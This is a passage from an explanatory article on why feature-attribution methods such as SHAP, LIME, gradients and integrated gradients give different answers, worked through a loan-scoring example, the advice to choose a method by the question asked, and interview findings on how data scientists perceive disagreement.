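# How practitioners choose between feature attributions that disagree

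## What SHAP, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients measure, and how they come to disagree

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each of a model's inputs, called features, contributed to a single prediction. In lending, the features might be the columns of an application form, such as income, savings, years in the current job and past bankruptcies. Suppose a model uses these to compute a risk score, and the lender refuses the application. The applicant will want to know why, as will the loan officer who has to defend the decision and the data scientist who built the model and suspects that it relies on something irrelevant. Most modern models are far too large to read like a short formula, so people compute an attribution instead. It might be bankruptcy +0.30, income +0.12 and years in job −0.05, where a plus sign marks a push towards refusal.

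Attributions can reveal flaws that a classifier's accuracy hides. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. But the attribution for one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

The many ways to compute the scores often give different lists for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement. The main answers were different top features, a different order among them, and opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Here, explanation disagreement means that two methods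 give different top features, orderings or signs for the same prediction of the same model. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often run into it.

### Four ways to score a feature

The simplest scores are the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of a model $f$ at an input $x$, which together form the gradient. Each is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives something more like an amount. Another, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, and the user chooses how much noise.

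A plain gradient has almost no settings, but using one is still a strong choice, because it measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

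Their remedy is integrated gradients. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to compare the prediction. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

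The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects. A loan application has no equally obvious baseline, since an income of zero is itself information about the applicant and usually counts against them.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Shapley values are a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Add the features one at a time in some order and note how much the prediction moves when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With $n$ features, and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present,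 the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Computing $v(S)$ involves a hidden choice about how to fill in the features outside $S$, since most models cannot run with columns missing. One can insert the values of a single baseline, values from randomly drawn rows of the data regardless of the present features, or only values that plausibly go with the present features. Under the third option, an applicant with a high income also gets the savings of someone with a high income. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP that way but, because it is hard to compute, approximate it by assuming that the features are independent. KernelSHAP, their version for any model, computes the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. An exact answer needs all $2^n$ sets of features, so in practice the software samples some of them.

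LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives each copy $z$ a weight that falls with its distance from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. It then looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

subject to a limit on how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Here the user has to settle the neighbourhood: how to alter the input, and how large to make the width $\sigma$, which decides how far away a copy can be and still matter. In the original version for text, the alterations delete words. For images, they grey out patches. So LIME too has to say what an absent feature looks like.

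### One model, one input, several answers

A small example brings all of this together. Suppose that a lender scores applicants with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ is years in the current job and $x_2$ is savings in units of $10,000. The first year in a job earns a full point and later years earn nothing. Each $10,000 of savings earns half a point. The lender approves anyone with 2 points. An applicant with three years in the job and $10,000 saved, the input (3, 1), gets 1.5 points and a refusal.

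At three years the job term is flat, so its derivative is 0. The derivative for savings is 0.5, so savings rank first under the gradient method.

For integrated gradients, we use the baseline (0, 0), an applicant with no time in the job and no savings. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the job term has slope 1 for the first third and is flat for the rest. Its average slope is therefore 1/3, which we multiply by the change in $x_1$, 3, to get a score of 1. Savings get 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, which is $f(3,1) - f(0,0)$, as they should. The derivative doesn't exist at the corner $x_1 = 1$, but this isn't a problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for neural networks with such corners, the scores match those for smoothed versions of the networks.

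Shapley values with the same single baseline agree. Changing the job from 0 to 3 years adds 1 point and changing the savings from 0 to 1 adds 0.5, whichever change comes first. The job therefore scores 1 and ranks above the savings, which score 0.5.

The baseline could instead be (2, 0), someone with two years in the job and no savings. The job term doesn't change between two years and three, so both methods now give (0, 0.5), and savings again rank first.

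LIME's attributions depend on its settings. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes a variant called C-LIME, which draws altered copies of the input from a normal distribution around it. The coefficient for the job then equals the share of copies that fall below one year, where the score is still rising. That share is about 0.02 at a width of 1, 0.16 at a width of 2 and 0.31 at a width of 4, and some of the copies have negative years in the job. The coefficient for savings is 0.5 at every width, so savings always rank first on the raw coefficients. But a coefficient is a rate, and a user who wants amounts may multiply it by the feature's value. The job then gets 0.07, 0.48 and 0.93 against 0.5 for savings, and the order flips at a width a little above 2. If LIME instead switches features on and off, with zero for "off", it gives 1 for the job and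 0.5 for savings at every width, because the model is exactly linear over those four combinations.

| Method | Setting | Job ($x_1$) | Savings ($x_2$) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | at (3, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
| Integrated gradients | baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | job |
| Shapley values | baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | job |
| Integrated gradients | baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
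| Shapley values | baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME, normal samples | width 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME, normal samples | width 4 | 0.31 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME, on/off with zeros | any width | 1 | 0.5 | job |

Every list in this table is correct, but each suits a different question. If the applicant wants to know what to change now, the gradient is the right list: another year in the job would add nothing to the score, while another $10,000 in the bank would raise it to 2, enough to get the loan. The list computed from the baseline (0, 0) shows where the existing 1.5 points came from, which is mostly the job. If the applicant wants to know why a colleague with two years in the job and no savings has a different score, only savings can explain the difference.

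Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. When features interact, the two methods can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

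Han and colleagues generalise this by showing that eight popular methods, including all the ones above, fit a linear function to the model and differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. They then prove that an explanation accurate over one neighbourhood always fails over some other one, unless the model is itself linear. In the loan example, $1 + 0.5\,x_2$ reproduces the score exactly for everyone with at least a year in the job, but is off by one point for someone who started today. This is why common advice is to decide on the question before choosing the method.

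### Why the name of the method is not enough

Saying "I used SHAP" doesn't tell a colleague everything, because the same method can be used to answer different questions. In the table, changing the baseline reversed the order even though the method stayed the same. The same happens with real data and software.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explained why a model turned down a high-income borrower on the lending platform Lending Club. They computed Shapley values twice, once against all applicants and once against only the accepted ones. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times, but the values for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were 0.00 in the first list and 0.02 to 0.03 in the second. Someone who saw only the first list would conclude that the borrower's credit score had nothing to do with the refusal. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues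 (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, found a sharper change in a credit-scoring model. Monthly income was the top feature for one applicant when the applicant was compared with all customers. Late payments and use of credit lines replaced it when the comparison was with customers who had defaulted, and the value for credit-line use changed sign.

By default, SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the data may contain no case with that average output. A SHAP list may therefore compare a refused applicant with an average that matches no actual applicant.

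How a method fills in absent features matters just as much. Merrick and Taly invented a hiring model for a moving company that recommends every man and ignores whether the candidate can lift. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, while KernelSHAP gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. All four values are exact, computed without sampling. The original definition gives credit to lifting because learning that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man, which raises the expected prediction. This result would badly mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination, and Merrick and Taly treat it as a defect.

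*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a standing dispute over KernelSHAP's approach, in which both sides publish their results as "SHAP values". Supporters argue that the approach tracks what the model itself does with a feature. Critics object that filling in values without regard to the other features creates data for people who could not exist, and that a model's output for such people is a poor guide to anything.

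LIME's scores also depend on its settings, which a data scientist leaves unspecified by reporting only that they used LIME. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses a version for tables that first sorts each numeric feature into bins. For one linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five pushed all of LIME's coefficients close to zero. The width of the neighbourhood, which mattered so much in the loan example, had no effect on the size of the scores in that setting. But *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), which studies tabular LIME under different assumptions, found that the coefficients roughly follow the gradient for moderate widths.

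Sarpong and Commey slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model. In the loan example, a gradient of 0 beside an integrated-gradients score of 1 shows that the model's job term has levelled off, though a reader has to know what each number measures to see this.

### When the disagreement is a mistake

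The lists so far have all been computed correctly, but some lists contain numerical errors. Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually suffice. Suppose a user of the loan model sets the number to two. With the baseline (0, 0), the points are (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 1), both on the flat part of the job term, so the scores are (0, 0.5) instead of the correct (1, 0.5). With 20 points the job score is 0.9, and with 100 it is 0.99.

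The faulty list is identical to the correct gradient, and also to the correct integrated gradients for the baseline (2, 0). You can detect the error by adding up the scores, which total 0.5 when they should total 1.5. This check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the scores to the right total however few sets of features it has sampled.

Sampling error can be large enough to change an attribution's sign. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals using 100 randomly drawn reference cases and got attributions of −10 for the hour of the day and +8 for whether it was a working day. The 95% confidence intervals ran from −36 to 15 and from −1 to 12, so neither sign was certain. With the full test set, the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 and 0.6 to 2.0. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software displayed a warning when users supplied *more* than 100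 reference cases. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the resulting uncertainty. Bugs can also produce wrong scores that look normal, for example if the code rescales the applicant's data but not the baseline.

A data scientist who runs two methods on a refused loan and gets two different top features cannot yet tell whether the methods are measuring different things, one of them has gone wrong, or both. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output, since a probability and the raw score behind it are different quantities, and that both divide the input into the same features. The next step is to compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features. The last is to rerun each method with more samples or steps and see whether its attributions change.

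## The advice to choose a method by the question being asked

Once the data scientist has ruled out errors, there may still be two correct lists for one refused applicant. The common advice is to define the goal of the explanation first and then choose the method that best meets it. Krishna and colleagues suggest this in the 2024 version of their paper. They prefer it to the rules of thumb that many of their participants reported, but give it only a few sentences. Others have worked the idea out in more detail, and they disagree about what counts as a goal.

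### Methods as local approximations

For Han and colleagues, the goal is to imitate the model over some region of inputs. In their framework, an explanation is a simple function $g$, usually linear, that approximates the model $f$ on altered copies of the input $x_0$. The user chooses how to alter the input, which means choosing a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of random changes $\xi$, and how to measure the error $\ell$. The explanation is the function with the smallest average error:

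$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The table gives both choices for each of the eight methods. Some methods fit the model's outputs on the altered copies, and others fit its slopes.

| Method | How it alters the input | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds normal noise of vanishing width | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | adds normal noise | slopes |
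| C-LIME | adds normal noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | multiplies it by a number just below 1 | slopes |
| LIME | switches features off, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches features one at a time | outputs |

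Their theorem that no explanation works over every neighbourhood also sets a minimum size for the error. In some neighbourhood, the error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple function over the whole input space. In the loan example, the best straight line misses the job term by a third of a point somewhere between zero and three years, so every linear explanation is off by at least that much for some applicant. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

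Han and colleagues say a method should recover the model exactly when the model is itself simple. If a score is 0.5 times savings and an applicant has savings of 4, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficient, 0.5, while the other five methods return the coefficient times the value, 2. For continuous features, they therefore recommend the first three methods, or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication. For yes/no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For features with several separate values, they find no existing method suitable and suggest designing a new one.

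This rule selects by type of data, and I doubt it selects by question at all.

The figure 0.5 is what one more unit of savings would add, and 2 is what the present savings have added. A rule that requires the coefficient gives everyone a rate, even those asking what a feature has already added. In the loan example, leaving the multiplication out of integrated gradients cuts the job's score from 1 to 1/3. Savings then rank first, and the list no longer shows where the applicant's 1.5 points came from.

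Where several methods pass the test, Han and colleagues leave the user to find the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context". That choice affected which methods did best in their experiments. They explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input were best at picking out unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad were best. Choosing a method because it did best on a benchmark therefore also means accepting the question that the benchmark tests, such as how the prediction responds to random noise.

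### A protocol for two lists that disagree

Sarpong and Commey treat the goal as a set of mathematical settings, several of which amount to plain questions. Choosing a baseline means deciding what to compare against, and choosing how to fill in absent features means deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. They hold that choosing a method means finding the settings that match the question the user intends to ask. They also propose a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement.

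1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. If one tool explains the lender's score and another explains the yes/no decision, the gradient of the decision is zero for every feature, because a tiny change to a score of 1.5 never reaches the threshold of 2.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features. If these differ, the lists answer different questions, and the data scientist has to decide which one they wanted answered.
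3. Measure each method's numerical error against a run with a much larger budget of samples or steps. This step would expose the integrated gradients computed with only two points.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the earlier steps matches.

The protocol is good at ruling out false alarms, but it doesn't check two of the conditions in the principle behind it. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a path and a way of perturbing the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can pass every step of the protocol and still split the credit for two interacting features differently.

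The protocol also starts after both lists exist, so practitioners can use it to explain a disagreement and still not know which list to use. For that choice, Sarpong and Commey offer a reporting checklist. Its first block, "Specifying the Question", covers the model and output, the definition of the features, and the baseline, but researchers could fill in all three without stating what anyone wanted to learn. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey even recommend a default, TreeSHAP, which is a fast and exact version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. A default is convenient, but it lets practitioners choose a method without asking what they want to learn.

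### Starting from what people ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products and, in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) built a procedure around it in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team collects questions from users, groups and ranks them, matches each group to a technique, and tests the resulting design against what the users said they needed.

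Their guide for the matching step lists LIME and SHAP under "Why?". Under "How to be that?", meaning how to get a different outcome, it lists counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Under "What if?" it lists plots of how the prediction changes as a feature varies. A rejected loan applicant who asks how to get the loan should therefore receive a counterfactual explanation, not a feature attribution. But the guide can't help a practitioner choose between LIME and SHAP when they disagree, because it lists both under the same question.

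Liao and colleagues tried the procedure on a system that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital stays. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to lower the risk. For the "why" questions, the team considered LIME and SHAP but chose another feature-importance analysis, for which it could reuse code from an earlier project. So even the procedure's inventors, when demonstrating it, used the question to choose only the type of explanation and seem to have chosen the specific method for convenience.

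Writing the questions down later helped the team recognize a flaw in its first design. The design listed changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk, including changes to past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. The users had said they needed actionable next steps, so the team could see that the design failed. The team then excluded features that can't be changed and linked the rest to actions, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

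### One refused loan, three askers

Take again the applicant with three years in the job and $10,000 saved, whose 1.5 points fall short of the required 2.

The applicant asks what small change would help. As before, the gradient suits this question, and the answer is to save more. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood also works, and neither method needs a baseline. But the advice does not settle how to compare different units. Someone with half a year in the job would get 1 point per year and 0.5 points per $10,000, and no formula can determine whether a year or $10,000 is easier for them to come by. The advice also leaves open how small a change has to be. At 0.9 years the gradient is still 1 point per year, but more time in the job can add only 0.1 points.

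An auditor who asks what separates this case from the approved ones needs a method whose scores add up to a difference between predictions, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients, with approved applicants as the baseline. Suppose there are three approved applicants: one with one year in the job and $20,000 saved, one with six years and $30,000, and one with half a year and $30,000. Comparing the refused applicant with each of them and averaging the results gives +0.17 for the job and −0.83 for savings. Relative to the approved applicants, the refused applicant's savings lower the prediction and time in the job raises it slightly.

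Here too, the auditor has choices to make. If they average the three approved applicants into one and compare against that, the job's score is 0. They might prefer to compare only with applicants who were barely approved. If features interact, they have to choose between Shapley values and integrated gradients. If they suspect discrimination, they should fill in absent features without regard to correlations. Otherwise they may conclude that the model relies on a feature it doesn't use, as in the hiring example.

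The developer asks whether the model uses the job field at all. A non-zero attribution from integrated gradients, or from Shapley values that ignore correlations, shows that it does, barring numerical error. A zero shows very little, because the gradient for the job is 0 at three years even though the model uses the field. A better test, which needs no attribution, is to change the field and watch the output. Cutting the job from three years to half a year lowers the model's score by half a point, so the model must use the field. If the score had not changed, the developer would have to decide how many values and applicants to try before calling the field unused.

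### Vague questions and surplus methods

People rarely ask questions as neat as these. In the hospital project, each participant asked between three and twelve questions, and the one who asked twelve had extensive experience with AI. Many questions were in clinical language that the team had to translate. When participants asked "why", some wanted to understand the patient, some wanted a next step, and some wanted to know whether to believe the prediction. A list of risk factors may help someone understand the patient without helping them judge whether the prediction is right.

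Liao and colleagues respond by asking people why they would ask the question and what a good answer would look like. This is more realistic for a design team with time for interviews than for a data scientist with a customer waiting. But data scientists often have questions of their own, and they can at least write down what they want to know in a sentence. Even a vague question rules out some options. For example, "What could I do now?" rules out a list of attributions computed relative to an applicant with no job and no savings, even if it doesn't determine which units to use.

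Another objection is that several methods may fit one question. The choice among them matters only if they disagree, and then the user can report the range. Sarpong and Commey recommend showing several methods in parallel in high-stakes settings. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, LIME and the model's decision rules side by side and leaves users to resolve contradictions with their knowledge of the domain. The paper applies the interface to German credit data and weather data, and three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions.

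Domain knowledge can reveal that a model is wrong, but it is a poor guide to which explanation describes the model correctly. A faithful explanation of a bad model *should* look wrong to an expert. An expert who discards it for that reason is choosing whichever explanation agrees with what they already believed.

### When popular methods cannot answer a simple question

A more serious problem is that a popular method may be unable to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole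 model.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature moves a little, for example that it rises or that it falls. They may use any decision rule, but they see only the attribution. Let specificity be the chance, in the worst case over models, that they keep the first hypothesis when it is true. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance that they reject it when the second is true. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method,

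$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the small interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that combine any of the hypothesised behaviours inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

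The loan model shows why it holds. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the job 1 and savings 0.5, and another year in the job would not change the model's output. If the job term instead rose by a third of a point every year, the scores would be the same, but another year would raise the output. If the term climbed to 2 points at two years and then lost a point each year, the scores would again be the same, but another year would lower the output. This can happen because completeness ties the scores to the total change in output between baseline and input, and does not constrain the slope at the input.

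This is a worst-case result, and attributions might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could identify which direction to move a feature and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

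None of this refutes the advice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes, which is close to the applicant's question. The auditor's question is about the total difference from approved cases, so a method for answering it should satisfy completeness. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a single method's scores, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that methods must disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves conclude that defining the task concretely is crucial.

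For the developer's question, they recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the developer wants to detect a 1% change in output when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five random queries catch a sensitive feature 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when features can act together. For ten features, they put it at roughly 20,000 to catch a sensitive feature over 90% of the time.

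So matching the method to the question is not always enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation reveals nothing about a model unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. Someone who picks the gradient for the applicant still needs some reason to think that the slope holds beyond very small changes in the input.

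### Choosing before looking

Another reason to follow the advice, which applies even if no method is good, is that someone who sees all the explanations first can pick a convenient one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to do this without changing the model or the data: switch to another technique, change a technique's settings, or rerun a random method until it gives a welcome result. Each chosen explanation is technically correct, which makes the practice hard to challenge.

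Goethals and colleagues give the example of a refused credit applicant whose case was run through ten algorithms for counterfactual explanations. One algorithm changed only the bank-account field, another changed only the field for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex. By switching algorithms, a bank could bring any feature into the explanation or keep a sensitive one out. Goethals and colleagues note that having a choice of explanations can be harmless, or even useful, when both sides want the same thing, as when data scientists debug their own company's model, but that it becomes dangerous when a bank explains a refusal to someone who may sue.

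Fixing the question before seeing the explanations removes much of this freedom. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under a criterion fixed independently of the results. In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the criterion is to change as few features as possible, the best explanation is that she would have been accepted if she were a man earning €28,000. The lender doesn't want to send that explanation, so it switches to the criterion of shortest overall distance. The best explanation is then that she would have been accepted with a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. Both criteria are reasonable, but the lender is cherry-picking because it chose the second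 after seeing the result of the first.

Outsiders can seldom see when the choice was made. Hinns and colleagues find that even auditors with full access to the procedure often cannot tell cherry-picked explanations from honest ones, and they favour standard procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Both papers deal mainly with counterfactual explanations and deliberate deception, but a well-meaning data scientist comparing SHAP and LIME has the same freedom to pick a preferred explanation, and may do so without noticing.

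Fixing the question in advance is only a partial safeguard. "Why was this person refused?" doesn't specify the baseline or the neighbourhood, so the lender can still try different settings and pick the result it prefers. A lender who knows the model well can also commit early to a question with a harmless answer. The safeguard is stronger when the applicant or a regulator chooses the question, and when the question specifies the settings.

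### Three marks of following the advice

One can observe whether practitioners follow this advice. The first sign is that they state their question before they see the outputs, which a dated note or written analysis plan would show. Participants have little chance to state a question first in a study where researchers show them two finished explanations and ask which they trust.

The second sign that someone is choosing by question is that their choice changes when the question changes. Someone who runs SHAP with the same settings for the applicant, the auditor and the developer is not choosing by question, even if SHAP suits one of their questions well. To observe this, researchers have to give the same person at least two questions about the same model.

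The third mark is that the person's reason refers to what they want to learn. "I want to compare this applicant with the ones we approved" qualifies. "SHAP is well documented" reflects a choice based on familiarity, and "this one puts income on top, as it should" reflects a choice based on expectation. Reasons are the easiest of the three marks to collect, but they are the weakest evidence because people can find a suitable reason after choosing, just as the lender found a suitable criterion.

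## Interviews with 25 data scientists about disagreeing explanations

The advice to start from a question matters most if practitioners regularly meet explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at technology and financial services companies in the United States whether they do. They first reported the interviews in 2022 and published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Each interview lasted 30 minutes and was semi-structured, meaning the interviewers had prepared questions but could follow up on the answers.

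All 25 data scientists used methods that explain one prediction at a time, such as LIME, SHAP and gradients, in their daily work. They used these methods to understand models and to explain the models to customers and managers. Sixteen had more than two years of experience with such methods, and the other nine had about 8 to 12 months.

The interviewers asked how often participants explain the same prediction with several methods, what they would call a disagreement between two of those explanations, and how often they encounter one. Twenty-two of the 25 said they almost always use several methods, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into some form of disagreement.

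### How far the 84% reaches

If the 25 were a random sample from a larger group, the share in that group would probably lie between 65% and 94%. But all 25 use these tools regularly, and nearly all of them run several methods at once. Someone who runs only one method has no second list to compare with the first, and so can't see a disagreement.

Running several methods may be much less common elsewhere. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract the methods from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and found that 86% used a single interpretation method. A hand check of 100 papers agreed with the model's extraction 98% of the time. Some researchers may have tried other methods without reporting them. Even so, the 84% from the interviews is a poor estimate of how often a genomics researcher would notice a disagreement.

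The figure also relies on the interviewees' memory, since they did not have to produce examples from their projects. Interviewees who said "often" could have meant every day or once a month.

They may also have counted differences that arose by chance. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and inputs, each time with a new set of 100 reference cases. For one neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in 96 to 97% of runs. With a model like that neural network, a data scientist might attribute a difference to the choice between SHAP and LIME when a second run of SHAP would also have produced it.

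### What the interviewees call a disagreement

Twenty-one of the 25 data scientists considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Two explanations disagree if their top features differ. Nineteen paid close attention to the sign of each contribution, and 18 to the order of the top features. Sixteen also looked at the relative order of particular features that interested them. One of these 16 often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals, and sees a disagreement if two explanations rank them differently.

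By these four criteria, two lists of the same ten features disagree even if only the ninth and tenth swap places. Almost any two methods will disagree when all four are applied to ten features, so it is not surprising that 21 of the 25 data scientists often find disagreement.

Differences in the scores themselves mattered little to the data scientists. Of the 25, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP reports Shapley values. They described Shapley values as adding up to the probability of the predicted class, but the values actually add up to the difference between that probability and the baseline's. They are still right not to compare the numbers, since a LIME coefficient may be a rate while a Shapley value is an amount.

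*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-risk system that rescales SHAP and LIME scores to a common range and averages them, in the hope of reducing the errors specific to each method. But it is hard to say what the average of a rate and an amount measures.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six measures that compare two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$, of the same prediction. Four of them use only the top $k$ features, meaning those with the largest scores regardless of sign. If $T_k(E)$ is this set for explanation $E$, then feature agreement is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common:

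$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both, and signed rank agreement only if both its sign and position match.

The remaining two measures compare features that the user selects, such as salary and credit score. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. For $m$ features without ties, it is

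$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of selected features that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. Method A ranks the number of prior crimes first (+), age second (−) and length of stay in jail third (+). Method B ranks age first (−), prior crimes second (+) and race third (+). With $k = 3$, the lists share prior crimes and age, and the signs match, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3. Neither shared feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

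For the last two measures, suppose that race comes fourth under method A and length of stay comes fourth under method B. Each of the four features then differs by one position between the methods, so the rank correlation is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Four of the six feature pairs keep their order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared top features | 0.67 |
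| Sign agreement | shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | shared top features in the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared top features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | closeness of the two orders, over selected features | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of selected features in the same order | 0.67 |

The result also depends on $k$. Feature agreement in the example is 0 for the top feature, 1 for the top two and 0.67 for the top three. Rank agreement is especially harsh, because a feature that moves by one place counts as much as one that drops off the list. The 2024 version of the paper therefore adds a softer measure, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses:

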